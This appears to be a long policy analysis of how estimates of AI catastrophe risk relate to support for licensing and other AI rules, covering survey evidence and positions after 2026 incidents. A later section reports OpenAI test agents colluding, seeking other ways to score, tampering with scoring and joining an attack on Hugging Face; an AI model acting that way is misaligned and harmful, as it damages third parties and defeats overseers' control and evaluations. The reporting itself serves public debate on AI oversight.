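In the discussion under Maxwell Tabarrok's essay, Richard Ngo argued that the added danger splits people who used to be allies. People who put the risk at 10 percent and people who put it above 80 percent both wanted more work on safety. But Ngo thought the measures that the second group considers sufficient might lead to a totalitarian state, or leave AI in the hands of governments that would do a worse job than companies of making it safe.

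The break-even formula shows how both groups can be reasoning correctly. Suppose a worldwide halt would cut the risk from AI in half but add a 10 percentage point risk of permanent tyranny, and that tyranny is as bad as extinction. The total risk would fall to 50 percent for someone who puts the AI risk at 80 percent, but rise to 15 percent for someone who puts it at 10 percent. Even if the halt costs no money, it lowers the total only when the starting risk is above 20 percent.

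Barnett agreed with Ngo, mostly because he thinks a delay would cause deaths from old age and disease. He found it plausible that a one-year pause could reduce the risk enough to make up for those deaths, but he doubted most explanations of how it would do so. He was open to such a pause but did not support it. He also feared totalitarianism.

Daniel Kokotajlo asked Ngo which seriously proposed rules had such a large downside. Another commenter pointed out that many proposals, including licensing and compulsory reporting, fall between almost no rules and a halt to all development. Ngo's argument works best against a worldwide halt or a government takeover of AI research, which would give a few people enormous power. An ordinary licence would add much less danger of that kind, so the starting risk needed to justify it would be much lower.

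Ngo thought that even very pessimistic people should be careful. He quoted another researcher, Scott Garrabrant, who argued that if you expect doom, your best hope is that you are mistaken, so you shouldn't take drastic steps that would do harm in that case. Suppose a woman is 80 percent sure that disaster is almost certain, and thinks that otherwise the risk is only 10 percent. If a halt would cut the risk by 5 points if she is right and add 30 points if she is wrong, it raises the risk by 2 points on average, so she should oppose it. If it would instead cut the risk by 10 points if she is right, and still add 30 if she is wrong, it lowers the risk by 2 points on average, so she should support it. So Garrabrant's advice is sound only for measures that would achieve little even if the pessimist were right.

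### Why Yudkowsky thinks licensing too weak

Yudkowsky thinks a halt is the only measure that would work. In a 2023 *Time* article, he explained that he hadn't signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause because it asked for too little. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title is almost literally their estimate. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reports that they want nations to ban advanced AI everywhere, along with its supporting computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms.

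On this view, ordinary licensing makes little sense. Officials could never safely approve a superintelligent system, and every licence for a slightly weaker system would bring superintelligence closer. Yudkowsky also argues that people have to get superintelligence right on the first try. alont explains that engineers usually learn from failures, but a capable enough system might prevent anyone from correcting it, and nobody may notice when a system becomes that capable. An agency that judged each dangerous system correctly 95 percent of the time would have only a 36 percent chance of judging twenty in a row correctly.

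Ball thinks a worldwide ban is practically impossible. Enforcing one would create a larger version of the problem that Narayanan and Kapoor see in licensing. Ball also doubts that making AI safe would take anything like the century he says Yudkowsky expects.

Yudkowsky's ban and Tegmark's licence could have much the same effect on the most advanced systems, since Tegmark expects that no company could yet meet the standard. But under Tegmark's plan, one company with a persuasive safety case and one panel of experts could end the ban, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no end date. They hope that people will eventually build superintelligence, but suggest first creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to manage the transition.

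### Accepting the risk for people alive now

Nick Bostrom makes the most developed case for accepting a high risk for the sake of people now alive. In his life-expectancy calculation, the threshold for accepting the risk is about 97 percent. He compares AI development to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

The 97 percent figure depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence raised people's average remaining life from 40 years to 60 without making those years any better, the same calculation would justify launching it only if the risk were below about 33 percent. The calculation also compares launching at once with never launching, but licensing would usually only delay a launch.

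When Bostrom's model includes a choice of launch date, the best delay depends on the risk and on how fast researchers can reduce it. If the risk is low, launching at once is usually best. At higher risks, waiting is often better, typically for less than ten years. The wait is longest when safety research makes fairly slow but steady progress, because a short delay is enough if research is very fast and waiting achieves little if it is very slow. If the risk is very high and research barely reduces it, it is best never to launch.

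Bostrom's assumptions also give a rough idea of when a year's delay would be worthwhile. If people have 40 years left on average and face the same risk of death every year, about 2.5 percent of them die during the delay. The delay must therefore improve humanity's chance of surviving the launch by enough to make up for those deaths.

| Risk of extinction if people launch now | How far a year's delay must cut it | Share of the risk |
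|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4 points | about a half |
| 20% | 2.1 points | about a tenth |
| 50% | 1.3 points | about a fortieth |

At the actual death rate of about 0.7 percent a year, the risk reduction needed to justify a delay is less than a third as large. Either way, the higher the risk, the smaller the share of it that a licence must remove to justify the delay. People who oppose licensing because it would delay the benefits of AI should therefore oppose it less as their risk estimate rises, unless they think a delay would make nobody safer.

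In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in the present circumstances. Another reader, commenting online, expected people to quote the paper that way whatever its caveats. Bostrom doesn't endorse the narrow focus of the paper's calculation on people now alive, and counting future generations would favour longer delays.

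Bostrom prefers a short pause just before deployment, so on his argument a licence to train a model would slow progress at the wrong stage. A licence to release one would come at about the right time, if the agency used the delay to test the system and then decided promptly. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, so anyone who relies on his argument still has to judge how competent the agency would be.

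## Do risk beliefs predict views on regulation in surveys?

In surveys of the public, people who see AI as more dangerous are more likely to want it restricted. The link is strong for severe measures such as bans, and weaker for support for having any rules, because most people want some. These surveys can't show whether fear is the reason people want rules.

In an 80,000 Hours interview with Dean Ball, Rob Wiblin said that the best single predictor of a person's views on AI governance is often how plausible they find a catastrophic loss of control. Ball fits this pattern, since he thinks a rogue AI is unlikely and opposes most of the proposed rules. He argued that companies are the most successful conquerors of the modern era, so an AI system seeking power would do better to create wealth than to start a war. But Wiblin was giving his impression of people who argue about AI, and testing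 it would require surveying many people about both the risk and the rules.

### Americans in 2023

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, come closest to testing whether risk beliefs predict views on regulation. They analysed the answers of 1,099 American adults to the AIMS survey (Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience), which ran from May to July 2023 with a sample that resembled the national population. Respondents rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree): that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent, people in the United States and future generations. The researchers averaged the four ratings to measure each respondent's perceived risk.

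Respondents also rated two sets of policies. One set covered public campaigns and government regulation to slow AI development. The other covered bans on AI smarter than humans, on data centres big enough to train it and on sentient AI. Average support was 4.8 for the policies to slow AI and 4.7 for the bans, both slightly above the midpoint of 4.

The next table shows the change in support, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in each belief. The calculation holds constant the other beliefs, age, sex, race, income, education and exposure to AI.

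| Belief | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Trust in government to regulate AI | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Conservative politics | −0.03 (not significant) | 0.04 (not significant) |

By these figures, someone who scored 6 on perceived risk would on average score about 1.9 points higher on support for slowing AI, and 2.4 points higher on support for bans, than a similar person who scored 2. Perceived risk was by far the best predictor, as Wiblin would expect.

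However, perceived risk here isn't the same as a risk estimate. Only one of the four statements concerned extinction and none mentioned loss of control, so many respondents may have been thinking of scams or lost jobs. Someone can also agree that AI "may be harmful" and still think a catastrophe is very unlikely.

Even after accounting for background factors, trust and perceived risk, more than half of the differences in people's policy answers came from something the survey didn't measure or from careless answers. Age, politics and the other background factors accounted for 6 to 8 percent of the differences. Adding the three kinds of trust raised this to 28 percent for slowing AI and 20 percent for bans, and adding perceived risk raised both to 46 percent.

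The measure of trust in government bears on doubts about regulators' competence, since two of its three questions asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI. Taken alone, it had almost no relationship with support for slowing AI or for bans. People who trusted the government also tended to trust AI companies and AI systems, and that trust went with less support for restrictions. When Bullock and colleagues separated the three kinds of trust, people with more faith in regulators were somewhat more supportive of both policies. Doubt about regulators therefore predicted opposition in this sample, but much more weakly than low perceived risk did.

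### Seven countries in 2025

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They asked whether AI is an opportunity or a risk for society, from 1 (always an opportunity) to 7 (always a risk), and how much people agreed that AI requires regulation. Average agreement was 5.28 out of 7, and national averages ranged from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China.

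People who leaned towards "risk" scored 0.63 points higher on support for regulation than otherwise similar people who leaned towards "opportunity". But people who chose the midpoint scored about 0.2 points lower than those who leaned towards "opportunity", so support didn't rise steadily with worry. People in the middle may have weaker opinions about AI in general.

Perceived risk was also not the best predictor here. The gap was 0.66 points between people with high and low education, 0.62 between those with high and low incomes, and 0.60 between those over 65 and those under 35. Left–right ideology made no significant difference. Together, the factors explained only 15 percent of the differences between people. This is probably partly because the question was vague, since someone can agree that AI "requires regulation" while thinking of privacy, copyright or weapons.

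The second part of the survey was an experiment on what kind of regulation people prefer. Each respondent compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals, three pairs each for AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. A proposal aimed either to protect people from AI harms or to strengthen innovation. Either government or technology companies would write the rules, which would apply nationally or internationally. A computer combined these features at random.

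A proposal's chance of winning rose by about 12 percentage points if it aimed for safety instead of innovation. Government-written rules and international rules each added only about 3 points. People who saw AI as risky preferred safety by a wider margin than people who saw it as an opportunity, but the two groups differed much less over who should write the rules and at what level. Ideology again predicted little.

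The experiment did not vary how strict the rules were. None of the proposals mentioned a licence, an audit or a ban, so the results don't show whether worried people would accept stricter requirements for developers. The results suggest that people can become more worried about AI without becoming much more supportive of government as the regulator, so a higher risk estimate may not overcome distrust of officials.

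### Whether to have rules, and how strict

A German survey separates whether to have an AI law from how strict it should be. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) uses telephone interviews with 1,506 people, which a polling company conducted for the federal government in June 2023. Ninety percent of respondents wanted legal requirements for AI.

The researchers fitted a Bayesian network, a statistical model that links answers that help predict one another and estimates how likely each answer is given the others. In the model, support for legal requirements was 93.4 percent among people who thought the EU's planned AI rules were not strict enough, and 72.9 percent among people who thought them too strict. This comparison groups people by their opinion of a law rather than by how dangerous they think AI is. People who want stricter rules would be expected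 to support legal requirements, so the more surprising result is that nearly three quarters of those who found the EU's rules too strict also did.

The survey asked whether people feared that AI would become uncontrollable, which is close to asking about loss of control. About 70 percent agreed at least somewhat. Among those who strongly agreed, 48 percent called the EU rules too weak, compared with 17 percent of those who strongly disagreed.

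The researchers calculated that this fear accounted for 87.7 percent of the variance in opinions of the EU rules but only 0.4 percent of the variance in support for having legal requirements. The larger figure is probably a share of the differences that the model can predict, not of all differences between people. Fear doesn't almost determine a person's opinion, since 35 percent of the most fearful people thought the rules appropriate.

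Fear of losing control was therefore associated with wanting stricter rules, but had little to do with whether people wanted any rules. The break-even formula predicts this, because people with very different risk estimates can agree on a rule that imposes little burden. Another explanation is that nine in ten people gave the same answer, so there was little disagreement for risk beliefs to explain.

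Unlike in the seven-country survey, politics had some effect. Support for legal requirements was 94 percent among people who intended to vote left and 88 percent among those who intended to vote right.

### Officials and AI researchers

Most people who fight over frontier AI rules are not ordinary members of the public, so surveys of officials should be more useful. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials of American counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT.

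Between the two surveys, the share of officials who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 percent, and the share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent. One would expect both increases if worry causes support for rules. But news coverage of AI, its uses and the political debate all changed in the same year, and the researchers could not rule out other influences.

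The difference between the parties is harder to explain by worry. Democratic and Republican officials expected similar harms and benefits from AI on most questions, but 84 percent of the Democrats wanted regulation in 2023, compared with 68 percent of the Republicans. Something other than expected harm, such as general attitudes to government, must account for much of that gap. Comparing the parties also can't show whether the more worried officials within each party wanted more rules.

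Officials mostly expected harms short of catastrophe. Eighty-three percent foresaw more surveillance and 69 percent more misinformation. Fifty-two percent said they did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI. Opponents of regulation who doubt regulators' competence can cite this result, although these officials would not regulate OpenAI.

Evidence about AI researchers is thinner still. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) compares AI researchers with the public, but only on AI systems that could have experiences of their own, such as feelings. The public tended to agree that such systems would be more dangerous to humanity than others (0.76 on a scale where zero is neutral). The public leaned slightly towards governments discouraging their development (0.30), while the researchers leaned against it (−0.53). The researchers leaned slightly against governments encouraging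 it, too (−0.22). These averages don't show whether the people who expected danger were the ones who wanted governments to act. They also leave out views on risks that don't depend on sentience, such as cyberattacks by AI systems.

### Can dislike of the remedy lower the risk estimate?

A person who opposes regulation might rate a danger lower because a higher rating would strengthen the case for regulation. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay, psychologists at Duke University, call this solution aversion. Campbell told Duke Today in 2014 that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem."

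Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, ran four studies, three of them on environmental science. In one experiment, participants read scientists' estimate of how much the world would warm, together with a possible remedy. According to IFLScience, 22 percent of Republicans accepted the estimate when the remedy was taxation or government regulation, and 55 percent accepted the same estimate when the remedy was new technology from the free market. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the remedy determined whether about a third of the Republicans accepted the estimate.

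The effect isn't limited to conservatives. In the fourth study, which concerned crime, supporters of gun control doubted the problem when the remedy was looser gun laws. But the samples were small, and the researchers said larger ones would give a clearer picture.

Other experiments, though not direct replications, support the general idea that people resist unwelcome facts. In *Science Denial Across the Political Divide*, participants worked out what a set of numerical results implied and then learned the correct answer. Both liberals and conservatives tended to reject that answer, and to distrust the researchers who gave it, when it conflicted with their attitudes.

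Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, has a related theory called cultural cognition. He argues that people judge dangers in ways that fit the values of the groups they belong to. People who prize individual freedom tend to doubt environmental dangers, because admitting them would justify restrictions on business, while people who distrust business tend to believe in them. Unlike solution aversion, cultural cognition could lead a person to deny a danger out of loyalty to a group even if nobody had proposed a remedy.

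In a study of about 1,750 Americans published in 2013, Kahan gave people a short test of careful thinking. He told some of them that people who accept climate change do better on the test, and others that people who doubt climate change do better. Liberals and conservatives both rated the test as more valid when they heard that their own side did well. This bias was largest among those who scored highest, so AI experts' skill at reasoning may not protect them from it either.

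In a later experiment with 3,000 people in the United States and England, Kahan and his colleagues varied what people read before judging a study of climate change. Groups with opposing values disagreed less about the study after reading about geoengineering (technology to cool the planet) than after reading about limits on emissions. This is close to what solution aversion predicts.

There doesn't appear to be a published version of these experiments on AI, but one would be simple to run. Researchers could give everyone the same evidence that a model can help people make biological weapons, tell half of them that the remedy is federal licensing and the other half that it is private auditing, then ask everyone how likely a catastrophe is.

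The answer would matter for the break-even test. Suppose an opponent of licensing estimates the risk at 2 percent when discussing licences and 8 percent when discussing private auditing. The $50 billion licence from the earlier examples breaks even at 5 percent, so only the lower estimate justifies opposing it. The opponent would cite that estimate as the reason for objecting, even though it was low partly because they already opposed licensing. Supporters can have the opposite bias. People who already wanted to restrain big technology companies may overrate the danger of AI because it strengthens their argument.

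### Why one survey cannot show the direction

A survey that questions people once can find that two opinions go together, but not which one came first. Suppose researchers question 1,000 people and get these results:

| | Support licensing | Oppose licensing |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about catastrophe | 400 | 100 |
| Not worried | 100 | 400 |

Eighty percent of the worried people support licensing, and 80 percent of the supporters are worried. These figures could arise because worry leads people to support licensing, because people choose a policy first and then adopt beliefs that justify it, or because distrust of technology companies makes people both worried and supportive of licensing.

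The German study doesn't prove whether fear that AI will become uncontrollable shapes opinions of the EU rules or the reverse. The fear accounted for most of the variance in those opinions, but the opinions also accounted for 28.6 percent of the variance in the fear. Cremaschi and colleagues drew an arrow from the fear to the opinions, but an algorithm chose it from answers that people gave in a single interview. The researchers had already ruled out some other arrows, such as any that led from opinions back to age or voting.

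Bullock and colleagues say their data could not test cause and effect. Adding survey questions can account only for the other causes that researchers think to ask about. If general anxiety made people both fear AI and want to ban it, and the survey didn't measure anxiety, perceived risk would look more important than it is.

Climate research has the same difficulty. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that belief in climate change strongly predicted support for a carbon tax or a cap on emissions among Democrats, independents and Republicans, and more strongly among Republicans than Democrats. Citing Campbell and Kay, they acknowledged that opposition to the policies might be reducing belief in climate change.

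Experiments can better test whether risk beliefs affect policy views. The seven-country survey included one, but it randomised the proposals, not people's beliefs about risk. It shows that adding a safety goal to a proposal makes people more likely to choose it, but not that making someone more worried would change their choice. To test that, researchers would have to give a random half of the respondents new evidence of danger and see whether their policy views changed along with their risk estimates. Interviewing the same people before and after a real incident would also help, though an incident can change their opinions of AI companies and the government as well as their fear.

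### Who the surveys leave out

Very few respondents opposed rules. In the German sample, about 150 people, a tenth of the total, didn't want legal requirements for AI, and hardly any of them would have had a view on computing thresholds or export controls. People who campaign against frontier AI rules usually object to a particular rule, so a survey that asked only whether AI requires regulation would probably have counted OpenAI as a supporter while it was opposing SB 1047.

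Views may also vary with wealth and status. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 respondents who had high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs with 6,446 who had none of these. The better-off group's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 percentage points weaker, and its preference for government over technology companies was 8.6 points stronger. Legislators and lobbyists mostly belong to this group, so a national average probably overstates how much they want safety put first. But the better-off group is also a poor proxy for them, because most managers have never read an AI bill.

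Wiblin's claim may hold better among people who argue about AI professionally, because they have thought about loss of control and many hold firm views on it, whereas members of the public may make up an answer on the spot. Among the people in earlier sections, Ball and Belrose combine low risk estimates with opposition to strict rules, while Tegmark and Yudkowsky combine very high estimates with support for something close to a ban. Sam Altman is an exception, since he signed the statement on extinction and his company still opposed SB 1047. But a few prominent people are not a representative sample, and people with extreme views attract more attention than people with mixed ones.

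Lobbyists are paid to hold a position, so they might give their employer's answer even in a private survey. Members of Congress have voters and donors to consider. Researchers could ask them in confidence for a risk estimate and a view on licensing, but Congress has only 535 members. If a fifth replied, the sample of about 107 would be too small to separate the effect of risk estimates from the effects of party, donors and home state.

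## Did opponents change their position after the AI incidents of 2026?

Few prominent opponents of frontier AI rules seem to have changed their minds by early December 2026. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta accepted that an AI company might be right to slow down, but neither supported a law requiring it to. The people who changed their positions most, such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, already thought the danger was serious.

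In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked another company, which gave everyone in the debate the same new evidence at the same time. Someone who opposed a rule because they thought the risk was low should have changed sides if the attack raised their estimate above the rule's break-even probability. Opponents who didn't change sides may have learned little from the attack, had a different reason all along, or raised their estimate by too little. For example, an opponent who went from 1 percent to 3 percent would still have been right to reject the $50 billion licence that breaks even at 5 percent.

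The incidents' effect on opponents' positions is hard to isolate because, in the same few months, Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, AI systems began to do more of the work of building their successors, and Americans elected a new Congress.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. It meant them to work separately, but they found a way to communicate, divide the work and share discoveries, according to The Indian Express. Some tasks were practically impossible to do as intended, so the agents looked for other ways to get a good score. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, and some tried to interfere with the scoring. Anthropic disclosed similar but milder incidents, and in September OpenAI reported six more cases of worrying behaviour. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and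 Beier, 2026) also mentions cyberattacks on government websites in Australia and the United States. Anthropic also admitted that people had used its models to try to develop biological weapons (Gonzalez, 2026, *AI fears hasten calls for regulation*).

The attack did little economic damage but had a large political effect. On the podcast ChinaTalk, the writer Jasmine Sun said that many journalists had dismissed talk of rogue AI as speculation until a real company got hacked because OpenAI couldn't control its own agents. She thought this worry had merged with Americans' existing anger about data centres. The host, Jordan Schneider, said the story resembled forty years of films about rogue machines, and that news of a chemical leak into a river would never have spread so far. The public reaction is therefore a poor guide to how much the attack should change a risk estimate.

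MacCarthy and Beier point out that the agents in the attack ran on models that OpenAI had not released, so requiring a licence to release a model would not have stopped them. The attack could therefore make someone more worried about AI but less convinced that this kind of licence would help.

### Did risk estimates rise?

Some people's risk estimates probably rose, but nobody seems to have measured the change. Measuring it well would mean asking the same people the same question before and after July, and no such survey appears to have come out by early December.

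Semafor reports that 272 experts surveyed by MIT gave 18 of 24 categories of risk a more than 10 percent chance of a "catastrophic" outcome before 2030. A single survey can't show whether these estimates have risen. The definition of catastrophe is also very broad, because it includes a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or harm to civilisation as a whole. At the official American value per life, a million deaths amount to a loss of $9 trillion, 90 times the financial threshold. If the experts mostly had $100 billion losses in mind, the $50 billion licence would cost more than it saved even if disaster were certain, because removing a tenth of the loss would save only $10 billion.

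Polls of the public have the same limitation. In September, 64 percent of Americans told AP-NORC that AI was developing "too fast", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). That answer doesn't include a risk estimate, and people could have given it because they feared for their jobs. In an exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two, and voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures against data centres, so many may have been thinking about electricity bills.

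Several insiders gave alarming estimates after the attack. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, wrote that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10 percent. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, thought it could happen by 2030. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that investigated the attack, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her figure compares the attack with a takeover, and is not the probability of one. These people already worked at AI companies or on AI safety, and a researcher whose estimate had stayed at 1 percent would have had less reason to post about it.

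#### How much should the attack change an estimate?

The answer depends on how likely such an attack would be if AI were going to stay under control. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter *Interconnects*, said on ChinaTalk that it wasn't surprising when "the model told to hack then hacks". He expected more incidents of this kind but thought human extinction was a very big jump from there.

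Two reasonable people could see the same attack and disagree about whether the licence is justified. Suppose both put the risk of catastrophe at 2 percent before July. If one thinks an attack like this is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a world that isn't, their estimate should rise to about 5.8 percent, which is enough to justify the licence. If the other thinks it is only 1.2 times as likely, which is closer to Lambert's view, their estimate should rise to about 2.4 percent, which is still too low.

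Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the clearest example of sceptics who changed part of their view. They had argued that companies would not trust AI systems with much until the systems had proved reliable. According to The Indian Express, they now acknowledge that companies have implemented basic controls less well than they expected, and that agents have become better at exploiting weak controls. They still don't think people are losing control of AI, because the agents were trying to complete tasks people had set, people could intervene, and the agents showed little sign of lasting goals of their own.

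Their proposed remedy also changed a little. They want companies to pay for harm caused by their AI agents, including during internal tests, and think that liability for breaking basic safety rules would encourage investment in control. According to The Indian Express's account of the debate, the case for slowing AI down would become much stronger if systems began to defeat serious attempts to control them. The attack didn't meet that condition because OpenAI's test environment was a weak attempt at control.

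### Who moved

The table compares what the main figures wanted before the attack with what they have wanted since. The later positions of Musk, Zuckerberg, Sacks and Delangue date from September.

| Person | Before the attack | After the attack | Reason that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Compulsory tests, with government power to block a model | The same kind of rules, plus legal limits on the pace of development | AI's benefits and the danger of authoritarian states getting ahead, so no pause |
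| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Compulsory federal tests, with no power to block a model | Slower development, outside evaluators and limits on superintelligence | Careful companies should not lose ground to careless ones |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Supported SB 1047 and a six-month pause | Agreed with Amodei | Long-standing fear of AI |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Opposed SB 1047 and a national regulator | Each company should set a safe pace, without an industry-wide slowdown | Customers and lawsuits already reward safety |
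| Donald Trump | Voluntary tests and a light national standard | Voluntary accord and "self-policing" | Competition with China |
| David Sacks | Accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators | Companies can slow themselves down, without a new approval process | Regulatory capture, China and existing liability law |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Unclear | Enforce and adapt existing cyber law | Existing law is probably enough |

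Amodei gave the attack as a reason for changing his mind, but he wasn't an opponent of rules. Anthropic had proposed its aircraft-style rules in June, and he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that they would cover only four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) judged that the proposals went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. Amodei thought stricter measures might become necessary, but didn't want to go further than the evidence supported.

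Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to slow down. He wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling powerful ones. He changed his position partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, as it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other reason was the attack on Hugging Face, which led him to fear that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The earliest date for that is March 2027, so nobody can check the forecast yet.

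In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. His proposals for a law include risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside the companies and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.

Altman's position changed more. By 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay, he had said he would consider slowing development. He then agreed with Amodei and promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The Straits Times' *To slow down or not?* quotes him welcoming a federal framework but adding that companies needn't wait for legislation. That month OpenAI urged Congress to adopt mandatory safety requirements, though its June blueprint had already proposed compulsory tests. Its bigger change was to accept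 limits on how fast and how far it would develop AI.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman called this "not a natural position for me", according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. Brockman's involvement is more surprising, since he had helped fund the main super PAC against strict AI rules. But supporting a limit isn't the same as supporting a law, and the Greek technology site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

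The proposed yardstick is also hard to enforce. OpenAI would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that scores are hard to compare between companies and miss some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. Someone who doubts regulators' competence could reasonably ask how an official would use perplexity scores.

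Musk's position hardly changed. He had already called AI potentially "more dangerous than nukes" in 2014 and signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause. His public reply to Amodei was "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* interprets this as support for Amodei's argument, not for any particular policy.

#### The opponents' new arguments

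Sacks still opposed rules for frontier AI, but his argument changed. In August, a month after the attack, he warned that compulsory testing would create long queues and put the United States at a disadvantage to China. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that Amodei thought frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", whereas he thought it "too powerful to centralize". On 13 September he answered the call for a slowdown with "go ahead", in a post that the conservative site Townhall (2026) reprinted. He admitted that he couldn't see what the companies saw in their laboratories, and he supported their decision to slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough. But he rejected an exemption from antitrust law, which stops competitors from making agreements that restrict competition, and he rejected any approval process that would replace product liability.

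Sacks therefore opposed a law even while granting, at least for the sake of argument, that p could be high. His argument depends on OpenAI and Anthropic being far enough ahead to control the pace by themselves. If they lead by three months, they can wait about that long before somebody else builds an equally dangerous model. After that, waiting only changes who builds it. MacCarthy and Beier describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company presses ahead because it fears the others will. Sacks also cites China as a reason to doubt a global agreement, but Chinese competition weakens the case for a voluntary American slowdown too.

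Zuckerberg argued that companies already have reasons to be careful, because nobody wants an agent that disobeys and companies fear lawsuits. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model from April to September to meet safety standards. This is a fair example, but OpenAI had the same incentives and still let hundreds of agents attack Hugging Face. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that run AI systems, also thought new rules "completely unnecessary" as long as companies didn't release unsafe products, but the OpenAI agents weren't a released product.

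Trump's position changed at least twice. After the attack, he floated more controls, according to Semafor. In September he dismissed the new safety concerns as a "hoax" during a phone call with Huang, and said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Two weeks later he announced an accord on AI safety with the heads of the largest companies. He seems to object to binding rules that might slow American companies down. He can't object to government intervention itself, because his administration restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models in June.

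Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, had the most obvious reason to want new rules because the agents had attacked his company. But in a September interview with Politico, which Townhall (2026) also quotes, he said, "I'm not even sure that we need to reinvent the wheel." He thought the law on cyberattacks worked well and needed enforcement and some adaptation. Adapting it could be difficult, because the main American hacking statute punishes people who intentionally break into computers, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended this attack. Delangue also has a business interest in avoiding licensing, which could restrict the open models Hugging Face depends on.

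### Slowing down by choice or by law

On 29 September Altman, Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang and Google's Sundar Pichai signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. AP describes it as voluntary and mostly about having internal and external auditors assess safety, though it left open the possibility of regulation. Amodei welcomed it because it recommended steps like the ones he had proposed.

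A signature on the accord is very weak evidence of what the signer believes. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, and Huang thinks new rules are unnecessary, but both could sign because the accord didn't commit either of them to a law. It gave Trump a way to respond to the attack without accepting regulation. It also gave the companies some of the credit for caution while binding them to little, since no court would enforce it.

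The difference between a promise and a law matters most when slowing down is expensive. Suppose a company would lose $5 billion by slowing down alone, because customers would move to its rivals, but only $1 billion if everyone slowed down. A company that already intended to slow down would want a law, which would save it $4 billion, while one that intended to slow down only until the headlines faded would prefer a promise. Amodei publicly made a version of this argument, writing that regulation was the most effective way to set the pace because it also covers companies that won't cooperate (quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*).

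Amodei wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, but Anthropic itself will wait only 14 days, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Anthropic also delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks. But it had released two new frontier models that same month, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian news report.

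The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* raises a harder problem with any speed limit on AI development. Satellites could count the missiles that Cold War treaties limited, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside American companies could check whether those companies kept to the limit, but they could check a Chinese company only if China let them in.

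The choice of evaluators has become part of the dispute. Sacks complained that METR was too close to Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent. *The American Conservative* makes the same complaint, and says that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That is $200 million a year, ten times the cost in the earlier example, where audits broke even at a risk of 1 percent. If ten companies paid that much for ten years and the audits worked no better, the break-even probability would rise to 10 percent. Evaluators with permanent access might well achieve more than ordinary auditors, which would lower that figure.

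### Liability, shares and votes

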